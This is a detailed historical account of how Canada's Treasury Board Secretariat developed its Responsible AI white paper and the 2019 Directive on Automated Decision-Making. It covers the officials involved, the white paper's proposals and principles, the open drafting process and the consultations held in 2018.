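# The origins of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making: the Treasury Board Secretariat's early AI policy work, 2016 to 2019

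## The Treasury Board Secretariat, the people and the dates

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a binding Canadian government rule that sets conditions federal departments must meet when they use software to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Jane Philpott, then the minister in charge of the Treasury Board, launched it in Ottawa on 4 March 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). By then, a few officials had spent more than two years on the subject. They first produced a white paper, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Government of Canada*, which was a discussion document with no legal force. Version 2.0 dates from April 2018 (Government of Canada, 2018).

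### Whom the Treasury Board can bind

The Treasury Board is a committee of the federal cabinet. Its chair is a minister called the President, and its other members are a vice-chair and four more ministers. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *About the Treasury Board*, the committee sets the public service's rules on money, contracts, staff and information technology. The Secretariat is the department that serves the committee, and its officials draft the rules and oversee their use.

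Section 7 of the *Financial Administration Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985) lets the Treasury Board act on "general administrative policy in the federal public administration". Banks and online retailers are outside that administration, so the Board cannot give them orders. The Directive affects companies only as suppliers, because it covers systems that departments buy as well as those they build. The white paper likewise covers only federal institutions' own use of AI.

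The Board's Directive does not cover every federal body. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts the number of covered institutions at about 97. The Canada Revenue Agency is not covered because its founding Act exempts it. The Directive applies to the Department of National Defence but not to the Canadian Armed Forces, because they do not meet the Financial Administration Act's definition of a department.

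The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Foundation Framework for Treasury Board Policies* divides the Board's instruments into mandatory and voluntary ones. Policies, directives and standards are mandatory. Policies set out what ministers and deputy heads (the officials who run departments) must achieve. Directives are more specific and require departments to take or avoid particular actions, while standards cover operational and technical detail. Guidelines and tools are voluntary. The framework does not classify white papers, so a department could disregard every recommendation in this one without breaking a rule.

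The deputy head, a department's top official, must apply a directive, monitor compliance, correct failures and report them to the Secretariat. If the deputy head and the minister cannot agree on what a mandatory rule requires, the deputy head must ask the head of the Secretariat for written guidance. If they still disagree, the matter goes to the Treasury Board. Non-compliance can lead to closer oversight and, in the rarer cases where it is deliberate, discipline. A directive is not a statute, but these management controls inside government give it much more force than a white paper has.

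### Fixed rules and learned ones

The white paper distinguished two kinds of software that can automate a decision. One is the closed-rule algorithm, a set of instructions that stays fixed until a programmer changes it. The programmer writes the questions beforehand (is this person over 18? a legal resident of Ontario?) and the answers determine the output. The white paper's example was tax processing at the Canada Revenue Agency, where legislation and regulations supply the rules, although the Directive does not cover the Agency.

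In machine learning, developers train an algorithm on data, and the algorithm learns patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. A program that recommends books, for example, improves as the customer buys more of them, without anyone changing its instructions. Some of these systems are neural networks, in which many small units each calculate part of the answer. The network stores what it has learned as numerical weights on the connections between the units, and it can be very hard to tell from those weights which features of a case mattered.

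The difference between closed rules and machine learning matters to a public service when someone contests a refusal. The drafters imagined a programme of small grants to exporters. With closed rules, officials would write the eligibility criteria and software would check each application against them. With machine learning, officials would decide only what counts as a successful grant, and the system would use data on similar firms to estimate which applicants were likely to succeed. Machine learning might find predictors that analysts had missed. But the law often fixes the criteria for a benefit, and a department facing a challenge has to show which criteria it applied. The drafters thought this might be difficult with the technology they had.

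They also pointed out that a department with strictly defined criteria can automate eligibility decisions using closed rules, without any AI. A department can refuse someone a benefit using either a fixed rule or a learned one, so a safeguard that applied only to machine learning would miss many of the decisions that affect people.

### Why the work began when it did

The 2017 federal budget committed $125 million to a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy to fund research and talent. In the spring of 2018, IT World Canada reported that the funding would run to 2022 and be shared by the Vector Institute in Toronto, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute and the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. In *How Canada can be a global leader in ethical AI*, McKelvey and Gupta (2018) objected that far fewer resources had gone to governance, ethics and social responsibility. Fenwick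 McKelvey taught media policy at Concordia University, and Abhishek Gupta had founded a Montreal group on AI ethics. Both had taken part in the Secretariat's consultation.

Slow public services gave the Secretariat a more practical motive. The white paper noted that an easier website is of limited use to a person who then waits weeks for an office to process a benefit application. Navdeep Bains, the innovation minister, and Scott Brison, then President of the Treasury Board, later made the same case to the public in BrainStation's *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence for All Canadians*. They promised that AI could reduce backlogs and processing times.

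In February 2018, Michael Karlin, the official who drafted the white paper, complained in Policy Options, a Canadian public policy magazine, that people were debating what AI would do to society but paying much less attention to what it meant for government to use AI itself.

These circumstances better explain why the work grew than why it started. If the Secretariat's dates are right, drafting began in October 2016, before the 2017 budget existed. Ashley Casovan, who later directed the team, gave a looser explanation in The 311 Podcast's *Governing A.I. with Ashley Casovan*, pointing to the experts at Canadian universities, a policy gap the team had noticed, and senior people willing to let them fill it. She thought much of it was luck. She was a participant speaking from memory after the Directive existed, and her account does not establish which of these came first.

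### The officials

Karlin worked at the Secretariat as a public policy advisor on AI and automation. Casovan said he came from a policy and ethics background and had worked at the Public Health Agency of Canada. She credited him with having "kick started" the identification of the issues, and recalled that he was the team's only member when she took it over. She said the team concluded through the white paper that automated decision-making was how the government was actually using AI at the time. Karlin was still working on government AI in November 2025, when Riehl's *Inside Ottawa's cautious experiment with an AI-powered digital help desk* described him as acting director of policy at the Canadian Digital Service.

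Noel Corriveau provided legal expertise. In a footnote to the 2018 paper *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, he gave his position as counsel with the federal Department of Justice, on assignment to the Secretariat as special advisor on artificial intelligence. The paper describes a questionnaire the team was still developing, which scores an automated system by its likely impact.

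Casovan was director of data and digital. She had studied political science and economics, built the City of Edmonton's open data portal and then worked on the federal one. Her portfolio at the Secretariat covered the government's data, its use of open source software and its AI policy. She told the podcast that she had felt "super fraudulent" when she took a job that involved AI, until she found that most of the questions people asked her were really about data.

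The Chief Information Officer of the Government of Canada, who led on information technology from inside the Secretariat, ranked above them. Alex Benay held the post for most of the period. He was appointed from the presidency of the corporation that ran Canada's science and technology museums, effective 3 April 2017, according to the notice reproduced in Librarianship.ca's *Appointment of New Chief Information Officer of the Government of Canada* (2017). His predecessor, John Messina, had held the post since August 2015 and was in office on the official starting date. Casovan named Benay among the leaders whose support gave the team room to work. Benay told IT World Canada that Canada's regulation of AI was "fragmented" and, as his own opinion and not the government's, that an algorithm serving citizens could not be a black box. The Prime Minister raised Benay's post to deputy-minister level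 from 2 July 2018. Benay left for the private sector in August 2019, five months after the launch, as The Wire Report's *Alex Benay moves to the private sector* (2019) recorded.

### Karlin's essay

Karlin's Policy Options essay is the fullest statement under his own name of his thinking during the drafting. He began with a loss of confidence in government, writing that trust in public institutions was falling worldwide, that the Auditor-General had repeatedly criticised federal services, and that well-known computing failures made government compare poorly with the private sector. He argued that AI might help with this by answering inquiries quickly or taking over tedious internal work.

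He also warned that biased data could bring discrimination into public decisions, and that some methods produced results so hard to interpret that they might not withstand review by a court or tribunal. He wondered whether opposition members of Parliament would have the means to question a programme that algorithms had partly designed. He therefore called AI "not a technology we should leap toward blindly". But he also opposed waiting, because delay would deny the public its benefits. He proposed taking small, deliberate steps and learning along the way.

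Karlin held that Canadians must have a clear way to challenge decisions about themselves. If a department reveals too little about how its algorithm works, a person who has lost a benefit cannot tell what to dispute, but if it reveals too much, people intent on fraud can shape their applications to suit the algorithm. He gave no rule for how much to disclose, and predicted that the right balance would be harder to keep than to reach.

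The dilemma is more serious for some systems than for others, though. When a closed-rule algorithm applies eligibility criteria from a statute, those criteria are already public, so explaining how they led to a refusal tells a fraudster little new. Secrecy is easier to justify when software looks for signs of fraud, because people who know the signs can avoid them more easily. Karlin's essay treats all algorithmic decisions alike, which makes the conflict look more general than it probably is.

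### The dates and where they conflict

Most of the chronology comes from two official records. One is the timeline on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's web page *Responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, which runs to 2024 and so describes the early work in retrospect. The other is the version log at the front of the white paper, which lists successive drafts by day and month but not year.

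| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | White paper drafting begins | Official timeline |
| 21 July 2017 (year inferred) | Draft 0.1 of the white paper | Version log |
| October 2017 | White paper drafting ends; Directive drafting begins | Official timeline |
| 27 October 2017 (year inferred) | Draft 1.0, the first for open comment | Version log |
| January 2018 | Policy development "fully open to the public" from this month | BrainStation |
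| 10 or 17 April 2018 | Version 2.0 of the white paper | Cover and version log |
| 4 March 2019 | Launch of the Directive | Official timeline |
| 1 April 2020 | New systems must comply | Official timeline |

The first draft's missing year is 2017, because the log's entries run in order from July to the following April and the cover is dated 10 April 2018. July 2016 would be before drafting officially began. In the log, version 2.0 is dated 17 April, a week later than the cover, and described as the version for formal translation. Perhaps someone finished the text on the 10th and sent it to the translators on the 17th.

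The start date of October 2016 is less certain because only the timeline supports it. The first numbered draft came nine months later. Research and rough notes could easily fill that gap, and the log does label its earliest versions "early concept".

Drafting continued after October 2017, which is better read as the date when the paper went from a small circle to a wider one. The log lists five versions after draft 1.0, with changes including a new introduction and new sections on security, inclusion and cybersecurity. The timeline also describes the paper as "developed in the open" between October 2016 and October 2017, but the first draft for open comment came out only on 27 October 2017.

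The ministers, Bains and Brison, wrote in December 2018, in the week of a G7 conference on AI in Montreal, and dated the openness from January of that year. According to the log, it began about two months earlier. Outside evidence supports the log: in February 2018 McKelvey and Gupta wrote that the Secretariat was "finalising the first round of public consultation", which fits an October opening better than a January one. The ministers may have been thinking of the Directive, on which the Secretariat held its first workshop with departments on 22 January 2018, or they may have meant that the work was open before January but not "fully" so.

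The evidence supports October 2017 fairly well as the start of work on the Directive. According to the log entry for 21 November 2017, the drafters had taken a risk test out of the white paper because "it belongs more in directive format". So within weeks of the official date they had a binding instrument in mind, though they may not have settled which kind. In an undated blog note, Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, linked to an early draft open for online comment and called it a new Treasury Board "standard", which would also have been mandatory.

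The first numbered draft of the Directive dates from 2018, as do version 2.0 of the white paper and many of the workshops and consultations. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on a government wiki, lists a "Draft 1.0" from that year, without a month. Both official records place the start of the work earlier, the timeline in 2016 and the log in July 2017 at the latest. No department had to follow the Directive in 2018. According to the wiki, it took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020.

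## What the white paper said and the principles that followed it

Version 2.0 of the white paper, written before the Directive bound any department, sets out what the Secretariat's officials wanted departments to do with AI. The officials wrote it mainly for deputy heads, chief information officers and the managers who design and run programmes. They also hoped to show researchers and companies what federal departments might need.

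The white paper excluded private-sector automation and general intelligence, meaning AI as versatile as a person, and covered only software built for a single task. It acknowledged using humanlike words for convenience, but stated that AI is still software and that an organisation that treats it as an agent gives up accountability for the results.

### Three areas of use

The first area was services to the public. With better search, someone could type "I've lost my job" and find Employment Insurance without knowing the programme's name. Chatbots could answer routine questions, as one named Emma already did for the United States immigration service. The white paper said departments should tell people when they were talking to a chatbot and give them another way to get help, from a human agent if one was available. A chatbot might give someone the wrong form or deadline, and the department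 would have to treat the chatbot as its own representative.

The second area was policy design and risk. Departments might forecast migration or forest fires, or work out which ports of entry were most likely to receive contraband. The white paper cautioned that such forecasts only extend past patterns. Many institutions already assigned risk scores to users of their services, mostly using closed rules.

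The third area was internal services. Software could search old briefing notes, draft the factual parts of ministerial letters, check contracts for mistakes and flag unusual spending. It could also help manage staff, a use that worried the drafters more.

The white paper called the three areas interdependent, and the overlap affects which safeguards apply. One of its examples was a border camera that looks for signs of risk and misreads the tic of a traveller with Tourette syndrome. Risk detection belongs to the second area, but here it sends a particular person to secondary inspection. The white paper's safeguards for individual decisions mostly concern people who apply for something, which the traveller has not done.

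### When software may decide

To decide on a benefit, an analyst reads the application, checks whether the information is believable and compares it with the eligibility criteria. The white paper said that in many circumstances software could do this faster than a person and just as well. Departments would have to judge case by case whether software should do it alone, depending on the type of decision and how much discretion it required.

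A department considering full automation would first have to confirm that the law allowed it and determine whether further legal authority was needed. It would also need a way to document how the system reached each decision, especially where the decision involved discretion and affected someone's rights. It should automate a process only after tests had given it high confidence in the results. The white paper expressed doubt that every programme needed equally strict controls, and promised a tool that would match the controls to the risk.

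The white paper identified a weakness in the obvious safeguard of keeping an official in the process. Unless someone tells officers to question the system, they must decide on their own to doubt a recommendation that looks authoritative. To question it well, they need both the original application and the system's reasons. The white paper therefore recommended that departments give officers that information, require them to record why they departed from a recommendation, and monitor the cases that went to them for signs of collusion or mismanagement.

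The record-keeping rule may work against its purpose by encouraging the undue deference that the drafters had identified as a problem. An officer has to write an explanation only when rejecting the recommendation, so accepting it is easier for a busy officer. Requiring reasons for a sample of acceptances too would have reduced the imbalance, but the drafters did not propose this.

The white paper said departments should warn people before they apply that an algorithm will process their application, and link to a plain-language page describing the system's data sources and recent audits of its performance. Applicants who are refused should be able to have an informed human assessor look at their case again.

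The white paper left open whether people should be able to opt out of automation beforehand, and called for more research. An opt-out would give applicants more control over their personal information, but running a second process alongside the automated one might be impractical and expensive. Human review after a decision meets some of the same need and costs less, because officials spend time only on refusals that applicants contest. It does less for someone who objects to an algorithm handling their data at all, because the algorithm has already handled it by the time an official reviews the case.

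### What a model can infer about a grant applicant

The white paper gives the example of a hypothetical grant programme. An institution wants to predict which grants will succeed, so it trains a model on data about past applicant companies, their officers, and how the grants turned out several years later. The model associates women who have changed their names with a high risk of business failure.

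The model inferred from a correlation across past applicants that an applicant's name change was relevant to her business. No applicant had told the institution this, and the correlation doesn't establish that it is true of the next applicant. The white paper gives simpler examples of such inferences. A name can suggest someone's ethnic background, and an address can suggest income or health. A department may therefore hold sensitive information that it never asked for and that nobody has verified.

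The white paper did not treat this as wrong in itself. It said that "the test lies in how this insight is used", and that here the institution should compensate for the bias so that these women have an equal opportunity to receive the grant. It did not explain how. Deleting the name-change field might not be enough, because the paper warned elsewhere that a model can recover an excluded characteristic from correlated variables. But an institution that wants to correct the scores, or check whether a correction has worked, needs to know which applicants belong to the group, so fair treatment could require it to keep using the sensitive inference.

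The meaning of "bias" in the example is also unclear. The correlation might come from poor records, or it might accurately reflect past failures that had other causes, such as unequal access to credit. Better data would help only with poor records. The drafters' remedy suggests that they wanted equal opportunity in both cases, even if predictions became somewhat less accurate, though they never said so.

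The white paper was more cautious on privacy law. AI that used personal information had to comply with the *Privacy Act*, the federal law on how institutions handle that information. The paper treated AI as a new set of tools rather than a new programme, so a department would update its existing privacy assessment to cover the tools and any new data. For the grant programme, that update should cover what the model infers as well as what applicants write on the form.

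### The firmest proposals

The white paper's clearest prohibition protects public servants. It said that, with the technology of the time, AI should not make unsupervised decisions about human resources. Software that measures productivity needs a constant supply of data about each employee. The white paper compared this to ongoing surveillance and said it might damage mental health. It added that the software might also misjudge people who work effectively in unusual ways or at unusual hours. AI could still make recommendations to managers, provided that employees knew in advance where possible and could see the information about themselves.

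Decisions about employees always needed supervision, but members of the public had no equivalent protection, so a department could in principle fully automate a benefit decision. The white paper did not explain the difference, which is hard to justify by the stakes alone, since losing a benefit can hurt someone as much as a poor performance review.

Two further proposals dealt with the "black box" problem, the opacity of neural networks. Institutions "will have to" keep all the data used to train a system while the system was in use. They "may have to" develop their algorithms with their own staff or contractors, and keep ownership of both the algorithms and the input data, so that a private company did not gain part of the government's power to decide. The second proposal is weaker, because ownership would give an auditor access to a neural network without making its reasoning intelligible.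 The retention rule also has a gap, because someone might challenge a decision after the department had retired the system and deleted the data.

The white paper also found that no existing organisation had a clear mandate to handle complaints about biased data or algorithmic design. It suggested options ranging from an ad hoc "Automation Advisory Board" of internal and external experts to a permanent body with staff. The new body could review any automated decision-making and advise ministers on ethical design, especially before Cabinet approved a project. It could also examine algorithms that departments kept from the public to prevent fraud. The white paper gave it no power to stop a project or reverse a decision, and called for more research before choosing a model.

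### The seven principles

The drafters summarized their position in seven principles and announced that all future Treasury Board policy on AI systems in government would reflect them. Some are specific enough for an auditor to test, but others give only general direction.

| Principle, in paraphrase | Could an auditor check it? |
|---|---|
| 1. People should govern people, and the public should perceive that they do | Hardly: an aspiration |
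| 2. Training should make systems reflect public-sector values and human rights obligations, and systems should reinforce those values where possible | Mostly an aspiration |
| 3. Organisations answer for what their AI systems do and should build systems that auditors can examine | Yes, by trying to reconstruct past decisions |
| 4. Organisations should be as transparent about AI systems as privacy and national security permit | In part: disclosures are visible, but "possible" has no fixed meaning |
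| 5. Organisations should have reliable fallbacks for failures and for people who cannot use the system | Yes, by switching the system off in a trial |
| 6. Diverse teams should develop AI systems and include people able to assess ethical and socioeconomic effects | In part: membership is a fact, ability a judgement |
| 7. Organisations should minimise harm to employees and, where feasible, create systems alongside those who will use them | In part: records can show whether employees took part |

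The first principle is the hardest to apply. Read strictly, it would rule out a refusal that no official had seen, yet elsewhere the drafters accepted that full automation might suit some decisions. They may have meant only that people should write the rules and remain available to correct mistakes. The reference to perception adds a separate requirement, because applicants could believe that a machine had judged them even if officials were in charge. A survey could measure that belief, but the principle sets no target.

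The third principle is harder to apply to neural networks, and for these the drafters recommended focusing on training data, tests and audit findings. They expected the courts to decide how much explanation the law required, and to demand more for a machine's decision than for a human case manager's.

### A draft without a final edition

Version 2.0 is visibly unfinished. The page for a message from the Chief Information Officer contains only "(to come)". Near the end, an editor's query about whether to thank contributors "in this version" remains below an acknowledgement that already thanks them collectively. Part of the passage on privacy assessments appears twice. The executive summary is section 3 in the contents list but section 4 in the text, probably because someone inserted the Chief Information Officer's page without updating the list.

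The version log marks this text for translation and places it under a heading about consideration by senior management, so officials evidently meant to take it further. But the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official timeline, which lists the launch of the Directive and the release of a later guide on generative AI, records only that the white paper was drafted.

One secondary account, Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle au sein du gouvernement canadien*, refers to a white paper on digital disruption published in 2017. This summary of a 2019 article by McKelvey and MacDonald then describes a consultation that led the Secretariat to write "Responsible AI in the Government of Canada", which it treats as a second document. The two are probably the same paper, because the cover of version 2.0 carries both names, one as the title and the other as the series. The 2017 date fits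 the first draft for open comment, so the paper was "published" then only in the sense that outsiders could read a draft.

The Secretariat probably never issued a final edition. The omission of one from a timeline doesn't prove this, but no other evidence points to a text later than version 2.0. The seven principles are therefore a proposal by officials, and since the draft shows signs of being unfinished, it is doubtful that senior management ever approved them.

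### The Guiding Principles

The government did publish another list, the Guiding Principles. *Guidelines for Government Procurement of AI in Canada*, an article by the law firm Gowling WLG, includes an early version with five commitments. The government would measure the impact of its AI. It would be transparent about when and how it used AI, starting from a clear user need and public benefit. It would explain AI decisions meaningfully and let people challenge them. It would share source code and training data as openly as it could while protecting personal information, system integration and national security. Finally, it would train the employees who developed and used AI.

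The article is undated and apparently comes from mid-2020, so it is better evidence for the list's wording than for its date. The list probably goes back to an international agreement. On 22 November 2018, Canada and the other members of the Digital 9, a group of governments that cooperate on digital services, agreed on guiding principles for responsible government use of AI, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada welcomes leading digital nations into the Digital 9* (2018). The group, which also included Estonia, Israel and the United Kingdom, later became the Digital Nations. According to the Government of Canada's *The Digital Nations*, the group adopted the agreement at its Jerusalem summit under the formal title Shared Approach on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence.

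Neither official account prints the agreed principles, so the evidence that they match Canada's five is circumstantial. Both sets are called "guiding principles", and the promise to develop and share "tools and approaches" would suit an agreement between governments. The government also explicitly links the later Canadian list to the Shared Approach. The white paper's seven principles cannot have come from the Jerusalem text, because version 2.0 of the paper is seven months older.

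The Digital Nations endorsed an updated Shared Approach on 13 November 2023. The Government of Canada's *Guiding principles for the use of AI in government*, on a page dated 30 May 2024, lists twelve points that it describes as aligned with that approach. The government's main web page on the subject, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government*, still directed readers to the Guiding Principles in June 2026.

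| Subject | White paper's seven | Five-point list | Twelve-point list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government of people by people | Yes | No | No |
| Rights and public values | Human rights and public-sector values | No | Risks to legal rights and democratic norms |
| Openness about the use of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanations and challenges | No, only in the body of the paper | Yes | Yes, possibly with human review |
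| Accountability | Accountable organisations, auditable systems | Impact measurement only | Oversight throughout a system's life |
| Source code and training data | No | Share as openly as possible | Publish these or other relevant documents |
| Fallback when systems fail | Yes | No | No |
| Diverse development teams | Yes | No | No |
| Employees | Limit harm and involve them | Train them | Train them |
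| Environmental effects | No | No | Yes |

Transparency is the only commitment that appears in all three lists with little change. The right to an explanation and a challenge became more prominent. The white paper recommended human review in its body but left it out of its seven principles, whereas both later lists include a way to contest decisions. Accountability almost disappeared from the five points and returned in the twelve.

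Much of the longer list is new. It covers the lawful collection of training data, intellectual property, controlled test environments and public engagement, and mentions the needs of Indigenous peoples. Under the point on bias and inaccuracy, which covers tools that generate text or images, departments should help users tell AI output from human work. The environmental point may have been influenced by the Digital Nations, whose members committed in 2021 to reducing the environmental impact of their digital operations, though no official source makes that connection.

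The commitments in the longer list were not always firmer. A department could meet the one on publication without releasing any code, because it offers a choice among impact assessments, source code, training data, audits "or other relevant documentation". None of the twelve commitments sets a deadline or names a responsible official.

Neither list kept the white paper's principle that people should govern people. The closest point is the twelve-point list's statement that remedies for an automated decision "could involve human review, where applicable". Such review might give some people a correction after the decision, whereas the white paper's principle concerned who holds authority from the beginning. Neither list kept the principle of a reliable fallback either, though it was one of the easiest to test.

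The coverage of employees changed just as much. The 2018 white paper raised concerns that public servants would lose their jobs to automation or become anxious about it, and it urged departments to involve unions early in planning. The Guiding Principles mention public servants only as people who need training to build or use AI.

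## How the drafts were opened to outsiders and what that achieved

People outside government could read and comment on both the white paper and the Directive while officials were still writing them. Michael Karlin gives the fullest description of how this worked in Accenture Federal Services' podcast *Exploring AI in Government Ep 4* (2019). By then he had left the Secretariat and was leading data policy at the Department of National Defence.

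According to Karlin, academics, civil society groups and companies first helped to write the white paper, while the government moderated between their competing ideas. The officials then wrote the Directive in a Google document and regularly posted the link on social media. Anyone with the link could comment, suggest wording and watch the officials write. Karlin said the aim was to build trust. Version 2.0 of the white paper also survives as a Google document, so the officials probably used a similar method for both.

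Opening the drafts let people object before the wording was settled. In a conventional consultation, a department publishes a finished draft, collects submissions and revises the text in private. But officials still decided which of the suggestions on the open drafts to keep, and a link on social media mostly reaches people who already follow the subject.

In February 2018, while the white paper was still in working drafts, Karlin published a magazine essay in Policy Options, *Deploying AI responsibly in government*. He urged government to "work openly" and argued that civil society and opposition parties needed enough information to question the government effectively. The essay was a chance to reach other readers, but he didn't mention that his own team had a draft open for comment.

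### The figure of 255 and the claim to be first

Karlin, speaking from memory, told the podcast he thought "around 255" people or organisations had contributed. His figure was for the white paper, not the Directive. He said they helped to write text, but did not distinguish those who drafted whole passages from those who left a single comment.

No other source confirms the figure of 255. The white paper's acknowledgement thanks "participants in all sectors" without naming or counting them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official timeline credits "several" experts from universities, civil society and government. This does not necessarily contradict the higher figure, because the entry covers the period up to October 2017 and the first draft for open comment appeared only at the end of that month.

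The timeline also gives attendance figures for three meetings in 2018. They add up to about 245, which is close to Karlin's number but doesn't support it, because the meetings took place after most of the work on the white paper was done. The attendees of at least two were also mainly or entirely officials, and some people probably attended more than one.

Karlin also said of the Directive that crowdsourcing an administrative policy was "the first time we ever did that in Canada". By "we" he probably meant the federal government, since he offered no comparison with provinces or cities. This claim also rests on his word. McKelvey and Gupta, who took part in the white paper consultation, wrote that the Secretariat was "piloting" the method, which suggests that it was new to the Secretariat, though not necessarily to Canada.

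There is better evidence that the drafting was open. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Consultation Workshop on Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2019) described the Directive as developed openly, with contributions from civil society. The laboratory, a Montreal research group, wrote this note about a workshop it had attended on 11 April 2019, after the Directive took effect, so it may have been repeating what the organisers told it about the drafting.

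### What changed between the drafts

The white paper's version log is the best evidence of how the text developed. It omits the years, so the years in the table are inferred.

| Version | Date | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 21 July to 16 October 2017 | Six releases, with no changes described |
| 1.0 | 27 October 2017 | First draft for open comment |
| 1.1 | 6 November 2017 | New introduction; new section on security and user access |
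| 1.2 | 21 November 2017 | New sections on inclusion and cybersecurity; new box on treating AI as humanlike; revisions on policy work and on how government works; risk test removed |
| 1.3 | 7 December 2017 | Shared with "FNIGC" and several companies |
| 1.4 | 5 March 2018 | Sent to the Privacy Commissioner |
| 2.0 | 17 April 2018 | Version for translation |

The acknowledgement in the Government of Canada's white paper says contributors could take part "from conception to completion". According to the log, however, the first draft opened for public comment was the seventh version. Some outsiders may have seen earlier versions, but by October officials had been circulating drafts for three months.

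Every change of content listed in the log dates from the first 25 days of open comment. Outsiders may well deserve credit for the additions, but the officials could equally have been planning them already. The officials had been issuing new versions every few weeks before they opened the draft, and the log has no description of what changed in those versions.

The log also leaves out some changes. Version 2.0 has a section on financial management that is missing from its table of contents. The table of contents does include the cybersecurity section, so someone updated it on or after 21 November. The financial section was probably added later, unless someone forgot to list it. The table of contents also includes a section called "Model Design and Outcome Biases", but the text has no such heading.

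The log shows that the section on inclusion was added in November, but by April neither the contents list nor the text had a section with that name. Some of its material may survive in the passages on bias, which warn that software trained on incomplete data can fail people with rare disabilities or unfamiliar accents. Without the November draft, it is impossible to tell whether the officials moved, shortened or cut the section.

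### The meetings of 2018

While outsiders commented online, the Secretariat also held meetings, mostly about the Directive. The timeline lists them.

| Date | Meeting | Participants listed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | First session with departments | Over 100 people, from 17 listed bodies or groups of bodies |
| 13 February | Design session for the Directive, with the government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons | The Secretariat and the departments for immigration, innovation and employment |
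| 16 February | First meeting of an AI policy working group | Hosted by Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry |
| 28 May | AI Day | 120 people from industry, universities and government |
| 12 June | Department of Justice task force on AI | 25 representatives, including specialists in human rights, intellectual property and commercial law |
| 18 September | Consultation with the Office of the Privacy Commissioner | No number given |
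| Undated, probably between 18 September and 12 October | Sessions in Toronto and Montreal on the Directive and the Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Included the Université du Québec à Montréal, the research institute CIFAR, Osgoode Hall Law School and the AI Impact Alliance |
| 12 October | Lunchtime session with a group of government "entrepreneurs" | No number given |

Most of these meetings were between officials. That made sense for a rule that departments would have to follow, and the January session included bodies as different as the border agency and the Canada Council for the Arts. But the entries list participants from universities or industry only for AI Day and the Toronto and Montreal sessions. The Privacy Commissioner is independent of the departments but is still a public official.

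It is not clear how much AI Day had to do with the Directive. A registration notice, Treasury Board Secretariat of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Day* (2018), advertised an event in Toronto on the same date, 28 May, and another in Montreal the next day, both under the heading "Regulatory Reviews". The Toronto event may have been AI Day, since the dates match and the names are similar, but nothing else connects the two. If it was, many of the 120 people may have come to discuss what AI could do for regulators.

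The Toronto and Montreal sessions are therefore the clearest evidence that outsiders discussed the Directive face to face before its launch. They took place about five months earlier, late enough for participants to respond to a draft, but the timeline does not record what anyone said.

### Who is missing from the lists

The entries for 2018 list no unions, although the white paper advised departments to involve unions early when they automated work. They also list no organisations representing benefit claimants, immigrants or refugees, whose cases the software would help to decide.

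These gaps do not prove that anyone was shut out. Several entries give only examples of who the participants "included", and the online drafts were open to anyone with the link. Karlin counted civil society groups among the white paper's contributors, and some of them may have represented claimants or migrants. A union official could also have commented without appearing in any published list.

The later entries make it a little more likely that unions are missing from the earlier ones because they were not involved. For a 2022 review of the Directive, the Secretariat listed more than 30 groups, including "bargaining agents" (the Canadian term for unions in their negotiating role), the Canadian Human Rights Commission and networks of federal employees from disadvantaged groups. So by 2022, at least, the people who compiled the timeline named unions when they knew unions were involved, though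 the Secretariat's record-keeping may have improved by then. For a later AI strategy, the Government of Canada's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service* included an appendix of data about the people who took part online. Nothing comparable exists for the white paper.

Open drafting suits people who have the time and knowledge to edit a policy document. Someone who has just lost a benefit is unlikely to be looking for a draft to comment on, and may learn that software was involved only after being refused. *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine*, a legal assessment of the finished Directive, described its transparency provisions as a "game-changer" but called for a specific procedure for complaints and feedback from affected people and communities. Unlike an invitation to comment on a draft, such a procedure would reach people when they had a reason to speak.

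### What outside observers made of it

The earliest judgement came in February 2018 from McKelvey and Gupta, who had taken part in the online consultation. They praised it for allowing "us and others to collaborate on the ensuing guidelines". They saw the draft's attention to narrow uses, such as chatbots and software that writes web pages, as a sign that the government understood the risks in its own work. They hoped the final report would lead to strong guidelines that guaranteed transparency, accountability and fairness.

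Their praise is good evidence that people outside government could contribute, but they had contributed themselves and so were not neutral about the result. They also wrote that the Secretariat had worked closely with "the AI community", a much narrower group than the public. They called for a national effort that gave priority to marginalised voices, and for Canada to work out how to include Indigenous knowledge in its strategy. These recommendations were about Canadian AI policy as a whole, but they apply to the Secretariat's consultation too.

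McKelvey still supported the work when he spoke to the House of Commons ethics committee. In the remarks published by openparliament.ca, he said the Treasury Board's work on impact assessments showed that the government could lead in governing AI. He asked for awareness "that the rollout is done transparently".

A 2019 article by McKelvey and MacDonald, *Artificial Intelligence Policy Innovations at the Canadian Federal Government*, is more critical, though probably not of the Secretariat. According to Université Laval's French summary, they described the Secretariat's public consultation as mainly a consultation of experts, and they doubted the purpose of a consultation by the innovation department. They thought the government had undermined trust in consultation by openly asking for the public's opinion while quickly settling its policy.

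The summary attributes that haste to "the Government", so a reader could easily take it as a criticism of the white paper. But the preceding sentence names the innovation department, and the next point treats the Secretariat's assessment tool as a good example of involving people beyond the technology sector. The two passages on the Secretariat are compatible, because a consultation can include lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers and still consist mostly of experts.

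The second case was a symposium on AI and human rights that Global Affairs Canada organised with universities. Student teams from ten universities studied possible regulation, and their recommendations went to the foreign minister. According to the summary, the results were uncertain. Contributors to the white paper had an advantage over the students because they were commenting on a text that officials were already writing and intended to use.

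In September 2018, Molnar and Gill published *Bots at the Gate*, which examined how automation could affect the human rights of immigrants and refugees in Canada. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a paper on the algorithmic system Canada uses to sort visa applications, still cites it.

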